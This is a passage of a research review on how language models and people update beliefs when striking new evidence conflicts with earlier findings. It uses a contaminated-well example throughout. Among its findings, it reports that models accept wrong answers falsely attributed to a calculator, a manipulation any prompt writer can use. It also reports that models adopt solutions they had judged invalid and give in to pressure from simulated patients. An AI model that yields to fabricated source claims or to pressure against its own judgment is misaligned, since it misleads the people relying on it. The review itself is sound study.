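Both rows contain the same evidence, so Bayes' rule gives 51% for either order. Under the model, the final belief leans toward whichever evidence came last. This recency effect comes from the adjustment rule, and vividness plays no part in it.

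Hogarth and Einhorn expected the last items to count for more when people state a belief after every item and the items conflict. They expected the first items to count for more when people judge only once, after a short series of simple items. They also expected people to grow less responsive as a series became longer, which favors early items. A villager who has followed the tests as they came in is therefore likely to give the report extra weight. Someone who reads all eleven results in one sitting and then makes up her mind may lean toward the tests if they come first in the file. Reordering the items and judging them again is an easy way to check for either effect.

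### Doctors after a bad outcome

Laboratory tasks don't show whether experienced people make these mistakes when the stakes are high. Doctors are a good group to study because they see many patients, they know the published evidence, and hospitals record their decisions.

The economist Manasvini Singh examined about 86,000 deliveries at two academic hospitals for a 2021 paper in *Science*. After a patient had complications during a vaginal delivery, the doctor became more likely to perform a cesarean on the next patient, and after complications during a cesarean, more likely to choose a vaginal delivery. The next patient's condition did not explain the switch. The change was only a few percent, and Singh found small harmful effects on patients' health.

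A doctor can learn almost nothing about the next patient from one complicated birth, so switching delivery methods because of it would be an overreaction. But hospital records make it hard to rule out every other cause. Complications may cluster on busy or understaffed days, and those conditions might also affect how a doctor chooses to deliver the next baby. The previous birth was also both the most vivid case and the most recent, so the study cannot separate the effects of vividness and recency.

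Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues had found a larger change in 2006 among Ontario doctors who treated atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Warfarin prevents about two thirds of these strokes but sometimes causes serious bleeding. The researchers studied 530 doctors who had a patient hospitalized for bleeding while taking warfarin, and compared how they treated their other patients in the 90 days before and after. The odds that a doctor prescribed warfarin were 21% lower afterward, with a margin of error from a 38% drop to no change. The drop was larger among patients treated longer after the bleeding, as one might expect if the doctors remembered it better than the trial results.

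Large trials found that the benefits of warfarin usually outweigh the risks, even with bleeds counted. One more bleed should barely have changed a doctor's estimate, unless it exposed a problem in how that doctor monitored patients.

Choudhry and colleagues also studied doctors whose patients had a stroke while not taking warfarin. A stroke is at least as vivid as a bleed, so if vividness were the whole explanation, these doctors should have started prescribing the drug more often. Their prescribing did not change significantly. A doctor may feel more responsible for harm from a drug she prescribed than for harm a drug might have prevented, which would explain the difference better than vividness does.

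## How language models weigh new evidence against old

Language models are easier to study than doctors. Nobody can calculate how far one patient's bleed should have changed an Ontario doctor's mind, but researchers can read off the probability a model gives each possible answer, add one new item to its prompt, and read the probabilities again. They can then compare the change with the one Bayes' rule requires. The model retains nothing from earlier trials, so they can repeat the experiment with many other items.

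### The evidence-integration law

Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials of this kind on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Their most detailed measurements come from nine of these models doing arithmetic. In a typical problem, 4 × 28 + 15, the correct answer is 127, but the prompt gives a calculator's result as 137.

Before showing the report, the researchers measured how probable the model found each answer. Suppose it gave 127 a probability of 60% and 137 a probability of 15%, so the odds of 137 against 127 were 1 to 4. Bayes' rule would multiply those odds by the report's likelihood ratio. The evidence-integration law describes what the models did instead:

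final odds = (earlier odds)<sup>prior weight</sup> × tilt

The first step shrinks the earlier odds toward even. With a prior weight of 0.5, odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 2, because the square root of 4 is 2. The second step multiplies the result by the tilt, a factor in favor of the reported answer. A tilt of 2 then makes 137 as probable as 127, whereas a Bayesian would need a likelihood ratio of 4. If the prior weight is 1 and the tilt equals the likelihood ratio, the law is Bayes' rule. The law closely resembles Grether's formula, but the tilt replaces the likelihood ratio and its exponent.

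For a Bayesian, the tilt depends on how often the source is right and on how it errs:

tilt = chance that the source is right ÷ chance that it gives this particular wrong answer

If a calculator is right 99% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 100 wrong answers, it gives each wrong answer 0.01% of the time, so the tilt is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900. The same arithmetic applies to the clerk who wrote down the winning lottery number. Kawada and Kellis measured tilts from about 1,100 to more than four quadrillion. To justify the largest, a source would have to give that particular wrong answer less than once in four quadrillion tries.

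One study measured a model's prior weight by showing it the same problem with many different wrong answers, some of which it had found fairly plausible beforehand and others not. The study plotted the log odds the model gave each answer after the report against the log odds it gave before. The slope of the line is the prior weight. A Bayesian's slope is 1 whether the source is good or bad, because a better source raises the whole line without changing its slope.

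All nine models had overall slopes, the weight they gave their own earlier leaning, between 0.20 and 0.65. The slopes ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 when a user stated the answer and from 0.00 to 0.44 when a tool such as a calculator returned the same answer. Every model gave its earlier leaning less weight after a tool's report than after a user's. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, gave it no weight after a tool's report.

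All nine models accepted a user's wrong answer more often when the user claimed to have got it from a calculator than when the user said they believed it. Nothing in the prompt proved that a calculator existed, so anyone who can write text into a prompt can make the same claim.

A slope below 1 isn't always a mistake. If a model expects the source to make the same errors it does, a report of a tempting wrong answer is weaker evidence than a report of an odd one, so a Bayesian's line would be flatter too. But this reason applies better to people than to calculators, and the models discounted their own leanings more when the source was a calculator.

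### What these weights would do to the well

After the ten clean tests, the odds that the water is clean are 1,024 to 1. A prior weight of 0.5 reduces those odds to 32 to 1 before the new report is considered. If the report has a ratio of 99, as it does when the total false alarm rate is 1%, a Bayesian still favors clean water by about 10 to 1, but a reasoner with a prior weight of 0.5 favors contamination by about 3 to 1.

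| Prior weight | What the ten tests count for | Odds after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 10 to 1 for clean water |
| 0.85 | 362 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 for clean water |
| 0.65 | 91 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 for contamination |
| 0.5 | 32 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 for contamination |
| 0.2 | 4 to 1 | 25 to 1 for contamination |

The report overturns the ten tests at any weight below about 0.66, and the whole measured range from 0.20 to 0.65 lies below that.

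The discount also compounds, because the law applies again each time a message arrives. With a weight of 0.5, the original odds count for half after one message, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. If a model received the clean readings one at a time, starting from even odds, its odds for clean water would be 2 to 1 after the first reading and would rise toward 4 to 1 but never pass it, even after a thousand readings, because each reading doubles odds that the model has just shrunk. The laboratory's report would then leave contamination ahead by about 50 to 1. Kawada and Kellis found in their experiments with successive messages that a second agreeing message added less than it should, but nobody has tested a model on a long series like the village's.

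The extrapolation to the well has another weakness. In the arithmetic trials, the earlier belief was only the model's own hunch about a calculation, and the hunch was often poor, so it made sense to discount it. The researchers picked problems that the model got right between 10% and 90% of the time. On at least three quarters of the problems they could use for this comparison, the model's favorite wrong answer was initially more probable than the right one.

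The effect of a slightly wrong answer from outside depended on how well the model did alone. It raised the success rate from 0.4% to 16% on problems the model almost never solved alone, presumably by pointing it to roughly the right number, but cut the rate from 100% to 41% on problems the model always solved alone. A single rule for how far to trust a calculator, regardless of who is using it, would therefore be wrong for some problems.

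### Using an answer after rejecting it

A model might discount its earlier belief because it cannot tell that the new item is wrong. Kawada and Kellis tested this by asking the models to judge the same answers separately. One set of problems was logic puzzles in which the solver has to assign true or false to each of several statements to satisfy a list of conditions. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one is easy because it only requires going through the list.

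The models often rejected a wrong solution when the researchers asked whether it was valid. But when the models then had to solve the puzzle and were given the same solution as a report, they adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected. In problems from physics and biology, the rate reached 99.4% for one model reading genetic sequences.

Inside a Llama model from Meta, the researchers found a pattern of activity that distinguished valid answers from invalid ones, but strengthening or weakening it left the final answer almost unchanged. A model can therefore contain the information that a report is wrong without that information affecting its answer. In a Gemma model, however, changing the corresponding pattern did change the answer.

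In the village example, a model might write that the laboratory had probably swapped two bottles and still conclude that the well is contaminated. Asking the model whether the report is credible would be a poor way to predict how much the report will affect its conclusion.

### How many observations a belief is worth

Unlike a hunch about a sum, the village's evidence is in a logbook that a model could read. Experiments with coins come closer to that situation. Someone who starts with no idea how often a coin lands heads, and then sees *k* heads in *n* tosses, should put the chance of heads on the next toss at

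(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen it land heads 20 times in 40. Both should estimate a 50% chance of heads. If they then see the same toss land heads, the first should raise the estimate to 60% and the second only to 51%, because the second had seen more tosses before it.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this fact to measure how much evidence a model's belief is worth. They told nine open-weight models about a series of tosses, added 16 new ones, and asked for an estimate of how often the coin lands heads. By varying the share of heads in the old tosses and in the new ones, they could see how strongly each pulled on the estimate:

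worth of the old belief = 16 × (pull of the old tosses ÷ pull of the new tosses)

For a Bayesian who has seen 64 old tosses, the old tosses pull four times as hard as the 16 new ones, and the belief is worth 64. The models read the old tosses either as a written-out sequence or as a summary, such as 48 heads and 16 tails. The two contain the same evidence, but the models treated them differently:

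| How the models learned about 64 tosses | What the belief was worth, in tosses |
|---|---|
| Written-out sequence | 20 to 53 |
| Summary of the counts | 9 to 151 |
| Either form, after writing out the counts while reasoning | 58 to 67 |

The first row is consistent with Kawada and Kellis's law. Giving old tosses a weight of 0.5 is the same as counting half as many of them, so a worth of 20 to 53 out of 64 corresponds to weights between about 0.3 and 0.8. The second row isn't consistent with the law, because some models treated a summary as worth more than twice the evidence it described. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), came no closer to 64 than models with 8 billion.

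Li and colleagues conclude that the models carry forward an answer without the evidence behind it, and set their confidence in that answer by rereading the text. They tested this by planting a belief in a model's internal activity, with no matching text in the prompt. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, sixteen new tosses erased the planted belief, but a neutral passage of the same length about a town library did not. The belief survived new tosses in a third model with a different design.

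Writing out the counts restored almost exactly the right weight, but the models followed the count they had written even when it was wrong. A model that miscounted the village's logbook as four clean readings would presumably weigh it as four readings.

### Learning from one flip at a time

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters up to 100 flips of a coin, one per conversation turn, much as Edwards had shown people poker chips one at a time. After each partial history, it compared the probability that the model gave to heads on the next flip with the Bayesian answer.

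The models' estimates nearly always moved in the right direction, and the larger models separated coins with different biases more clearly. But the smaller models' estimates tended to stay too close to 50%, while the larger models' estimates often moved toward 0% or 100% when the right answer was far from either. If a coin lands heads three times in four and a large model's estimate for heads is close to 100%, the model is giving too much weight to the whole series of flips, not discounting the earlier ones.

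The model may also be choosing the more likely outcome rather than reporting the coin's bias. The task was to predict the next flip, and the best single prediction for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads. A model that has correctly estimated that rate could therefore still put nearly all its probability on the word "heads".

A second task avoided this problem. The models read 50 movie ratings by an unknown viewer, with the titles removed, then had to infer which of four types the viewer was and predict the viewer's rating of another movie. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predicted ratings did not reliably improve. The prompt gave only the average rating for each type, while the Bayesian calculation used the full range of ratings, so the models' predictions were bound to differ somewhat from it. But Samanta and colleagues also found a gap between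 what models inferred and how they used it in a medical task, where they rated cases of middling urgency too close to the extremes.

### Surprises and first results

Unlike coin flips, most surprising reports could have several causes for a reasoner to consider. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave people and language models short accounts of invented tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon tournaments, including who had beaten whom. Both groups judged how strong each athlete was, how hard each had tried and who would win the next match.

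Some accounts contained one odd result, such as a strong athlete losing to a weak one. The strong athlete may have been weaker than he seemed, or he may not have tried that day. A reasoner who considers both explanations should lower her estimate of his strength only a little. The researchers compared people's judgments with those of computer programs that used Bayes' rule to do this calculation, and on average the two were close.

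The language model in the comparison, Llama-3.1-70B, reacted more strongly. One loss to a slower athlete was often enough to cancel or reverse its estimate of who was faster, even when the other results pointed the opposite way. Wong and colleagues call this analysis tentative. They read examples but did not count how often this happened. They expected models trained to reason at length to do better.

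Akke and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search for the best combination of ingredients in seven problems from chemistry and biology, such as improving a protein or finding the right catalyst. Each model began with whatever it had learned in training about similar reactions. It proposed a small batch of experiments, received a few noisy results and proposed another batch, usually for ten rounds.

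The researchers estimated each model's beliefs in two ways. They had a second language model read the first model's written reasoning and judge how probable the first model seemed to consider each ingredient, and they made another estimate from the experiments the first model chose. The two estimates agreed well. Both tests of rational updating described earlier, corrected for measurement noise, showed that every model overreacted on every problem for which the researchers could measure beliefs.

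The models overreacted to new results in every round of the tests. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds, though this alone proves little, because a perfect reasoner would also learn most from the first results. Akke and colleagues infer that the first batch overwrote most of what the models had believed.

The chemical knowledge the models discarded was probably of some use, though not a great deal. The researchers also gave the models a version of each problem without any chemistry, in which the choices had names such as "Lamborghini" and "birch". Compared with that version, having the chemical information improved the models' results about as much as one extra batch of experiments would have, with a margin of error from slightly worse to about two and a half batches better. The models overreacted about equally in both versions, so the overreaction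 does not depend on having chemical knowledge to discard.

### Evidence that models hold on too long

Other experiments found the opposite error. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested models on rules that have exceptions. A model might read that Kitylus normally glow and that a certain object is a Kitylu, so it should conclude that the object glows. It then reads that the object is also a Deraw and that Deraws are an exception, so it should now conclude that the object doesn't glow. The invented words prevent a model from relying on what it learned in training, and a program works out the correct answer after every new fact.

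The study gave models that had just answered yes a new fact that either supported or defeated that answer. An unbiased model would be equally accurate in both cases. In 17 of 19 comparisons, covering nine models and two kinds of rule, the models were significantly more accurate when the new fact supported their answer, a pattern psychologists call confirmation bias.

The size of the bias varied widely by model and type of rule. On rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly about 97% of the time when the new fact supported its answer, but 3.5% of the time when it had to change its answer from yes to no, a gap of 94 percentage points. On rules about categories and subcategories, its gap was 25 points. Gemma-4-12B's gap on rules with exceptions was 8 points.

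Sadhu and colleagues also asked whether each new fact strengthened or weakened the case for the answer. GPT-5-mini correctly called a defeating fact "weakening" 95% of the time but changed its answer only 20% of the time. These facts defeated the rule completely, so the answer should have changed. If they had only made yes less probable, the model could have called them weakening and still consistently answered yes.

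Reluctance to revise can also keep irrelevant evidence from changing a model's answer. In puzzles with branching categories, some new facts concerned a different branch and should not have affected the answer. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on 36% of these, and GPT-5.1 on fewer than 1%. A model that never revised its answers would do well on these facts but fail when a new fact was relevant.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, the October 2026 study mentioned at the beginning, also seems at first to show that models are cautious. Models estimated the probability of claims such as that a drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a certain kind of cancer cell. They did this before seeing any evidence and again after each of up to 16 related experimental results. The right answer came from an experiment that the models were not shown.

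After all 16 results, Claude Opus 5 had moved toward the truth by an average of 1.39 decibans, the least of any model, while a version of Qwen3 that answered without reasoning had moved 4.37. Starting from even odds, these shifts would raise the probability assigned to the truth to 58% and 73%. The smaller shift doesn't mean that Opus 5 updated too little, because much of the evidence was weak. In one of the three fields, 88% of the results were inconclusive, and mostly inconclusive results should not change a belief much.

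The researchers also checked whether each individual change in a model's odds was the right size. When a model raises its odds on a claim tenfold, such claims should turn out to be true at ten times the odds of claims whose odds it barely changed. They fitted a slope to this relationship, where 1 means the changes were the right size and anything lower means they were too large. Qwen3's slope was 0.13, so a tenfold change in its odds corresponded to only about a 1.35-fold change in the real odds. Opus 5's slope was closer to 1 but still below it.

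A model can overreact to each result and still change little overall if its shifts partly cancel. Each probability came from a single answer, so part of the apparent overreaction is measurement noise of the kind Akke and colleagues simulated. The Opus 5 results are therefore weak evidence for either view.

Training corrected much of the error. When the researchers rewarded a Qwen3 model for accurate probabilities, its slope rose to 0.89, the only slope within the margin of error of 1. But accurate predictions did not guarantee a slope near 1, since another trained version predicted best overall and had a slope of 0.41.

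### Why the results differ

The strength of a model's earlier beliefs can't explain both why models sometimes cling to them and why they sometimes overreact to new evidence. Akke and colleagues note that earlier work found entrenchment when models knew a lot about the subject and received no new data, as in the tests by He and colleagues, and overreaction when models knew nothing useful and the new signals were weak. That pattern suggests that models defend strong beliefs and abandon weak ones. But when Akke and colleagues combined real knowledge with new data, the models still overreacted. In the puzzles by Sadhu and colleagues, the models had no outside knowledge to defend, yet they clung to their answers.

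It may matter more whether the new item contains a finished answer or only a premise. A model can simply repeat a calculator's report, but it has to work out a new answer from a fact about Deraws while its own earlier "yes" is still in the conversation. In both cases the easiest course is to repeat an answer already in the text, which would make a model overreact to the calculator and underreact to the exception. The chemistry results are consistent with this explanation, since the models kept proposing experiments that closely resembled those already in their prompts. When the researchers removed the record of past experiments and left a statistical tool that had learned from it, the models explored much more widely. Nobody has compared a finished answer with a premise in one experiment, which would test the explanation directly.

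Reasoning at length helps with some of these errors. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its confirmation bias on rules with exceptions fell from 67 percentage points to 1. The coin models weighed the evidence correctly when they wrote out the counts, and longer deliberation made one of Kawada and Kellis's models less likely to adopt answers it had rejected. But Akke's five models still overreacted after reasoning at length, as did Opus 5 at a high reasoning setting.

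The difference may be that exceptions and coin tosses have an exact answer that a model can reach by following steps, while an experiment on a related drug doesn't come with a likelihood ratio. The model has to judge how strong that evidence is, and more steps don't provide that judgment. Shao and colleagues' puzzles fit this account, since the prompts stated every probability and the strongest models answered almost perfectly. Given the error rates of the kit and the laboratory, such a model would probably calculate a 51% chance that the water is clean. With only the logbook, the report and the photograph, it would first have to estimate those rates, and the biology and chemistry experiments give much less reason to trust the result.

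Researchers could also reach opposite conclusions about whether a model has learned from evidence, depending on how they measure its beliefs. Li and colleagues asked three small models about the same 64 coin tosses in two ways. When Llama-3.1-8B predicted the next toss, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of heads raised its probability of heads by 7.4 points. When the three models stated how many heads they expected in the next hundred tosses, the same rise moved their answers by only 0.2 to 3.2 points.

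Sadhu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they reversed the order of their two questions and asked first whether a new fact strengthened or weakened the answer. With the same facts and rules, one Gemma model that had shown no bias on rules with exceptions now showed a bias of 26 points, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 67 to 82. The result of a test of whether a model gives new evidence too much or too little weight therefore depends partly on the question that follows the evidence, and a single figure such as a prior weight of 0.5 describes a model only for one kind of task, source and question.

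## How order, dates and withdrawn claims sway language models

The laboratory's report on the village's well comes after all the kit readings, carries the latest date and includes a photograph. A model that gave the report too much weight could be responding to any of these features, or it could be giving too little weight to its earlier view, as the models with a low prior weight did. Researchers can tell these causes apart by keeping the evidence the same and changing only its position in the prompt, its date or its wording. They can also withdraw an item after a model has relied on it.

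### The same observations in a different order

Observations like the ten readings of an unchanging well should count the same in any order, and statisticians call them exchangeable. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes how a language model might break this rule. The model's prediction for the hundredth participant in a simulated trial could depend on whether it had filled in the fifty-first participant or the ninety-ninth first.

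In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) tested the rule on a task that engineers face when experiments are expensive. A model sees a few points from an unknown curve and predicts the curve's height elsewhere. Lei and Cooper revealed the points one at a time, starting with the most informative, starting with the least informative, or in random order. After each point, they recorded the accuracy of the model's predictions and its confidence, measured by the probability it gave to the digits it wrote. As a control, they gave the same points to a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that fits smooth curves and calculates the uncertainty of the fit.

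The Gaussian process reached the same final state whatever order the points came in, but the language models could end in different states. The language models also lost confidence for a while and then regained it, although uncertainty should only fall, because each new point rules out some curves and never brings any back. Their confidence reached its low point earlier when the most informative points came first. When the least informative came first, the models stayed confident for longer and revised their predictions only slightly.

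Two of the sequences contained a single point that contradicted the curve suggested by the others, much like the laboratory's report. Lei and Cooper inserted it midway through one sequence and late in the other, at a place where the Gaussian process was confident of its prediction. The models' accuracy dropped abruptly both times, and it recovered less when the point came late, with fewer supporting points after it. The supporting points were the same in both sequences, so most of the difference must come from the position of the contradicting point.

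The models in that study, which included versions of GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen, answered without reasoning first. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* reports a test that also covers newer models and reasoning. For 256 claims in each of three fields of biology, the researchers put one strongly supporting experimental result among nine neutral ones, in first, fourth, seventh or tenth place, and asked for a probability each time.

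| Model | Extra weight for the strong result when it came first |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, answering immediately | +0.69 decibans |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | +0.20 decibans |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 decibans (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 decibans |

These effects are small. The largest would raise a probability of 50% to 54%. Claude Opus 5 showed a slight recency effect, giving the same result a little more weight when it came later. The evidence about the well is so nearly balanced that an effect of this size would change which answer is more likely, but only by lowering the chance of clean water from 51% to 49%. The nine other results were neutral, so the test doesn't show what happens when the last item contradicts everything before it.

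A companion test did use conflicting evidence. The researchers took a supporting result and made a copy with the effect reversed and the other details unchanged. They measured how far each result moved a model by itself, then showed the model both, averaging over the two possible orders. If a model reasons consistently, the shift from both results together equals the sum of the two separate shifts. GPT-5.6-sol missed that sum by 0.26 decibans and Claude Opus 5 by 1.55. Qwen3 missed it by 7.54 when it answered immediately, which is a factor of nearly six in the odds. Its reactions to two conflicting reports shown separately would therefore poorly predict its reaction to both together.

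Order has had larger effects when models choose between options. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to choose between two options, then swapped the options and asked again. The choice depended on the order in 30% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. Prompts designed to counter the bias made almost no difference. Huang and colleagues classify this result under "Information Processing & Salience", but their test measured listing order, so it is not evidence about vividness.

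### Reacting to the last outcome

A model that learns from its own results can also give too much weight to the latest one. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, compared 110 people with agents built on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each player chose between two options 100 times and saw the results of both after every round. In one task, option A always gave 0 points, while option B gained 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points per round. The rounds were independent, so a loss of 10 was evidence about B's overall odds but did not make a loss in the next round more likely.

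The models almost always avoided B immediately after such a loss, but one round later they chose it about as often as if the loss had never happened. In a second task, where the rare event was a gain of 10, they chose B much more often for one round, and then the effect faded. People, by contrast, were least sensitive to a rare event three rounds after it and became more sensitive as more rounds passed.

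Horowitz and Plonsky also compared every choice with a simple rule of picking whichever option had paid more in the previous round. Averaged over four tasks, the rule matched 67% of people's choices and between 78% and 91% of the models' choices. The models' figure depended on the model and on how the prompt presented the history. In one task, the rule matched 58% of people's choices and every choice the models made in an ordinary chat. The models had the whole record in the conversation, and they still tended to follow the last result when each new prompt repeated the full history.

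The models overreacted to the rare loss for one round and then ignored it. A model that treated the well this way would stop recommending the water on the day of the report and recommend it again after the next clean reading. Averages over the whole first task hide this pattern. People chose the losing option 71% of the time and the models 74% to 90%, so both seem to neglect the loss.

A loss of 10 is also the most striking number in the game, so its size could partly explain the reaction. But the same loss had almost no effect two rounds later, which suggests its position mattered more. Both models date from 2024 and were chosen because they were cheap, so newer models may behave differently.

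### A later date on the same text

A document's date is separate from its position in the prompt. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied dates in reranking, in which a language model sorts search results from most to least relevant. They gave seven models 100 passages for each of 129 search queries. After a model sorted the passages, they gave each one an invented publication date. The first passage was dated 1926, the second 1927, and so on to the last, dated 2025. Then the model sorted them again.

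All seven models moved passages with newer dates up the list. The average date of the top ten passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, and one passage moved 95 places. Larger models generally shifted less than smaller ones from the same company.

The design probably exaggerates the effect. Before the second sorting, the top ten passages had the ten oldest dates, so replacing any of them, even at random, would have made the top ten newer on average. The first sorting used no dates, so the figures also include any reshuffling that a second sorting would cause by itself. Putting the same date on every passage would have shown how much reshuffling that was.

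The researchers' other test is better evidence. Four open models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other one 2025, kept them in the same order and asked again. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reversed its choice in 25% of pairs, and the 70-billion version did so in 21%. The small version of Qwen2.5 reversed its choice in 12% of pairs and the large one in 9%. Some of these pairs may have been so close that any added words would have changed the choice, but the reversals all favored the later date.

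A preference for newer text is reasonable when the facts can change, but in these tests the dates were unrelated to the passages. Dates on real web pages can be nearly as uninformative. Fang and colleagues note that publishers can renew a page's date by correcting a typo.

Ranking documents by date can also distort a conclusion by limiting the evidence a model receives. Suppose the village keeps its records in an archive, and a search program passes only the first three documents to a model. If the program favors later dates, the model may receive the laboratory's report and only two of the ten clean readings. Even if it then applied Bayes' rule correctly, it would overstate the danger, because two clean readings give odds of 4 to 1 for clean water, while all ten give 1,024 to 1.

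### When support for a conclusion is withdrawn

When an item that overturned a belief turns out to be wrong, the right response is to give it no weight and see what the remaining evidence supports. As with the kit that cannot detect the bacterium, losing a reason to believe something is not a reason to believe the opposite.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether models answer correctly after a claim is withdrawn. They gave ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the scores of three candidates and told them to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. The prompt said that B had priority, so the answer was B. The researchers then withdrew B's priority and asked again. The correct answer was still B in half the cases, where B also had the highest score, and a different candidate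 in the other half.

Every model chose correctly before the withdrawal. Afterward, the models were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed. Park and colleagues adapted three existing sets of problems in the same way. One set requires keeping track of a changing situation and the other two require logical deduction:

| Task | Correct before the withdrawal | Correct afterward, answer should stay | Correct afterward, answer should change |
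|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Tracking a situation (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |

The models may have reached 93.1% without reconsidering the scores. A model that ruled out B and took the better of the other two would be right whenever the answer should change and wrong whenever it should stay. In some of their written reasoning, the models made this mistake, comparing only the two candidates who had never had priority. Qwen3-14B came close to following such a rule, with 17% correct when the answer should stay and 100% when it should change. Llama-3.1-8B was right more than 90% of the time in both cases.

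On the other three tasks, the models often had the wrong answer before the withdrawal, so those scores reflect both poor reasoning and poor revision. The withdrawal also came last in every conversation, just before the question, so some of the overreaction may be an ordinary recency effect.

When the answer should stay the same, brief written reasoning raised the score on the candidate task from 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling models to review the remaining evidence helped much less, adding an average of 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks in these cases, compared with 1.4 points for a general instruction to be accurate. Training on the candidate task worked best, raising the rate at which Qwen3-14B kept the right answer from 17% to 99.8%. But it improved the five trained models by an average of only 2 to 6 points on the other tasks when the answer should stay the same. The models may have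 learned the pattern of the task more than a general habit of checking the remaining evidence.

How much a withdrawn report should change the conclusion about the well depends on what else the village knows. Suppose three laboratories independently report contamination, each with a likelihood ratio of 99. Even after counting the ten clean readings, the odds of contamination are almost 950 to 1. If one laboratory withdraws its report, the odds are still nearly 10 to 1, so the conclusion should stand. A model that dropped the conclusion along with the withdrawn report would lead the villagers to drink from a well that is probably contaminated. If a single report had overturned the ten tests, its withdrawal should reverse the answer. Models handled such reversals well on the candidate task, but on two of the other tasks they gave the right new answer only about half the time or less.

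Experiments on false stories found that people tend to remain partly influenced by a claim after it is withdrawn. On the candidate task, the models more often made the opposite mistake, treating the loss of one reason for a conclusion as a refutation of the conclusion itself.

### What tests of vividness have measured

Researchers have directly tested vividness in language models only a few times, and most of these tests don't measure belief. The largest, *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), tests the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one named person than to a large anonymous group in the same need. Raiyan ran ten experiments on 16 models, with 51,955 trials. In the basic experiment, a model had $5 and read about either one person, with a name, age and short life story, or large numbers of people short of food. The models gave an average of $4.06 to the named person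 and $3.79 to the group.

That difference is 0.22 standard deviations, about twice the effect that a meta-analysis had found for a single victim in experiments on people. The effect in people is disputed, though, since a large preregistered replication found none for hypothetical donations. The models also varied widely. Eight gave significantly more to the named person, with a difference of 1.56 standard deviations for Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 gave significantly more to the group, and two models gave the full $5 every time.

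Instruction training seems to strengthen the effect. Llama 3 70B showed a difference of 0.47 standard deviations before this training and 1.38 after, though the two versions may differ in other ways. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of order in Qwen3, but this effect rose from 0.15 to 0.41 standard deviations when the models reasoned about the situation before deciding. It reliably disappeared only when Raiyan told them to reason about lives saved per dollar.

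None of this shows that a vivid story gave a model a false belief. There is no correct amount to donate, and a model can give more to a named child without misjudging how many others are hungry.

*OptimismBench* (2026) comes closer, because the models it tested estimated probabilities. One added sentence of favorable context raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet by 13 to 15 percentage points, and one unfavorable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. Starting from 50%, a rise of 14 points corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, almost as much as one clean reading from the village's kit. Whether that is too much depends on how much information, if any, the sentence added besides emotional color.

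*BAIT* (2026) also uses vivid material, but it tests whether models can find passages in news stories that are likely to bias a reader, including appeals built on one named victim. An article about Emma, a girl who died of a preventable disease, counts as such an appeal if it leaves out the wider figures, but not if it adds that the disease kills about 4,000 children a year in the region. A model could spot all such passages and still be swayed by them, much as some models adopted solutions they had judged invalid when working on logic puzzles.

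In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated patients press a model acting as an emergency doctor for a treatment. Some mention what friends or other doctors have done, and others cite a medical study. Comparing the two tactics doesn't cleanly test anecdotes against published evidence, because both come with pressure and a doctor can give in without believing the argument.

Li and colleagues compared a count with individual cases more cleanly in their coin experiments, and the count had more influence. They gave models sixteen new tosses, either as a count of heads and tails or as a list. For every 10-point rise in the share of heads among the new tosses, Qwen3-32B raised its estimate by about 5 points when it read the count and by 2 to 3 points when it read the list. People usually respond more to individual cases than to statistics, but a list of coin tosses has none of the detail that makes a case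 vivid.

To test this directly, researchers could give a model two reports with the same stated error rates, one in plain words and the other with a description of the colonies and a sick child, and compare each answer with the one that Bayes' rule requires. The puzzles of Shao and colleagues already state every probability, so adapting them would take only an extra sentence or two. None of the studies described here ran this test, so they do not show whether the photograph would sway a model that had already allowed for the report's strength, position and date.

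## How a reviewer should reconcile a striking item with earlier findings

Suppose the district appoints someone to settle the case of the well. The reviewer may be a person or a reviewing agent, meaning an AI system that checks or combines findings made earlier by itself or by others. The file contains ten clean readings, one report of contamination and a photograph, but no likelihood ratios. The reviewer has to work those out, or at least find out which of them could change the answer. A sensible procedure has seven steps:

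1. State the exact claim in dispute, including the place and date.
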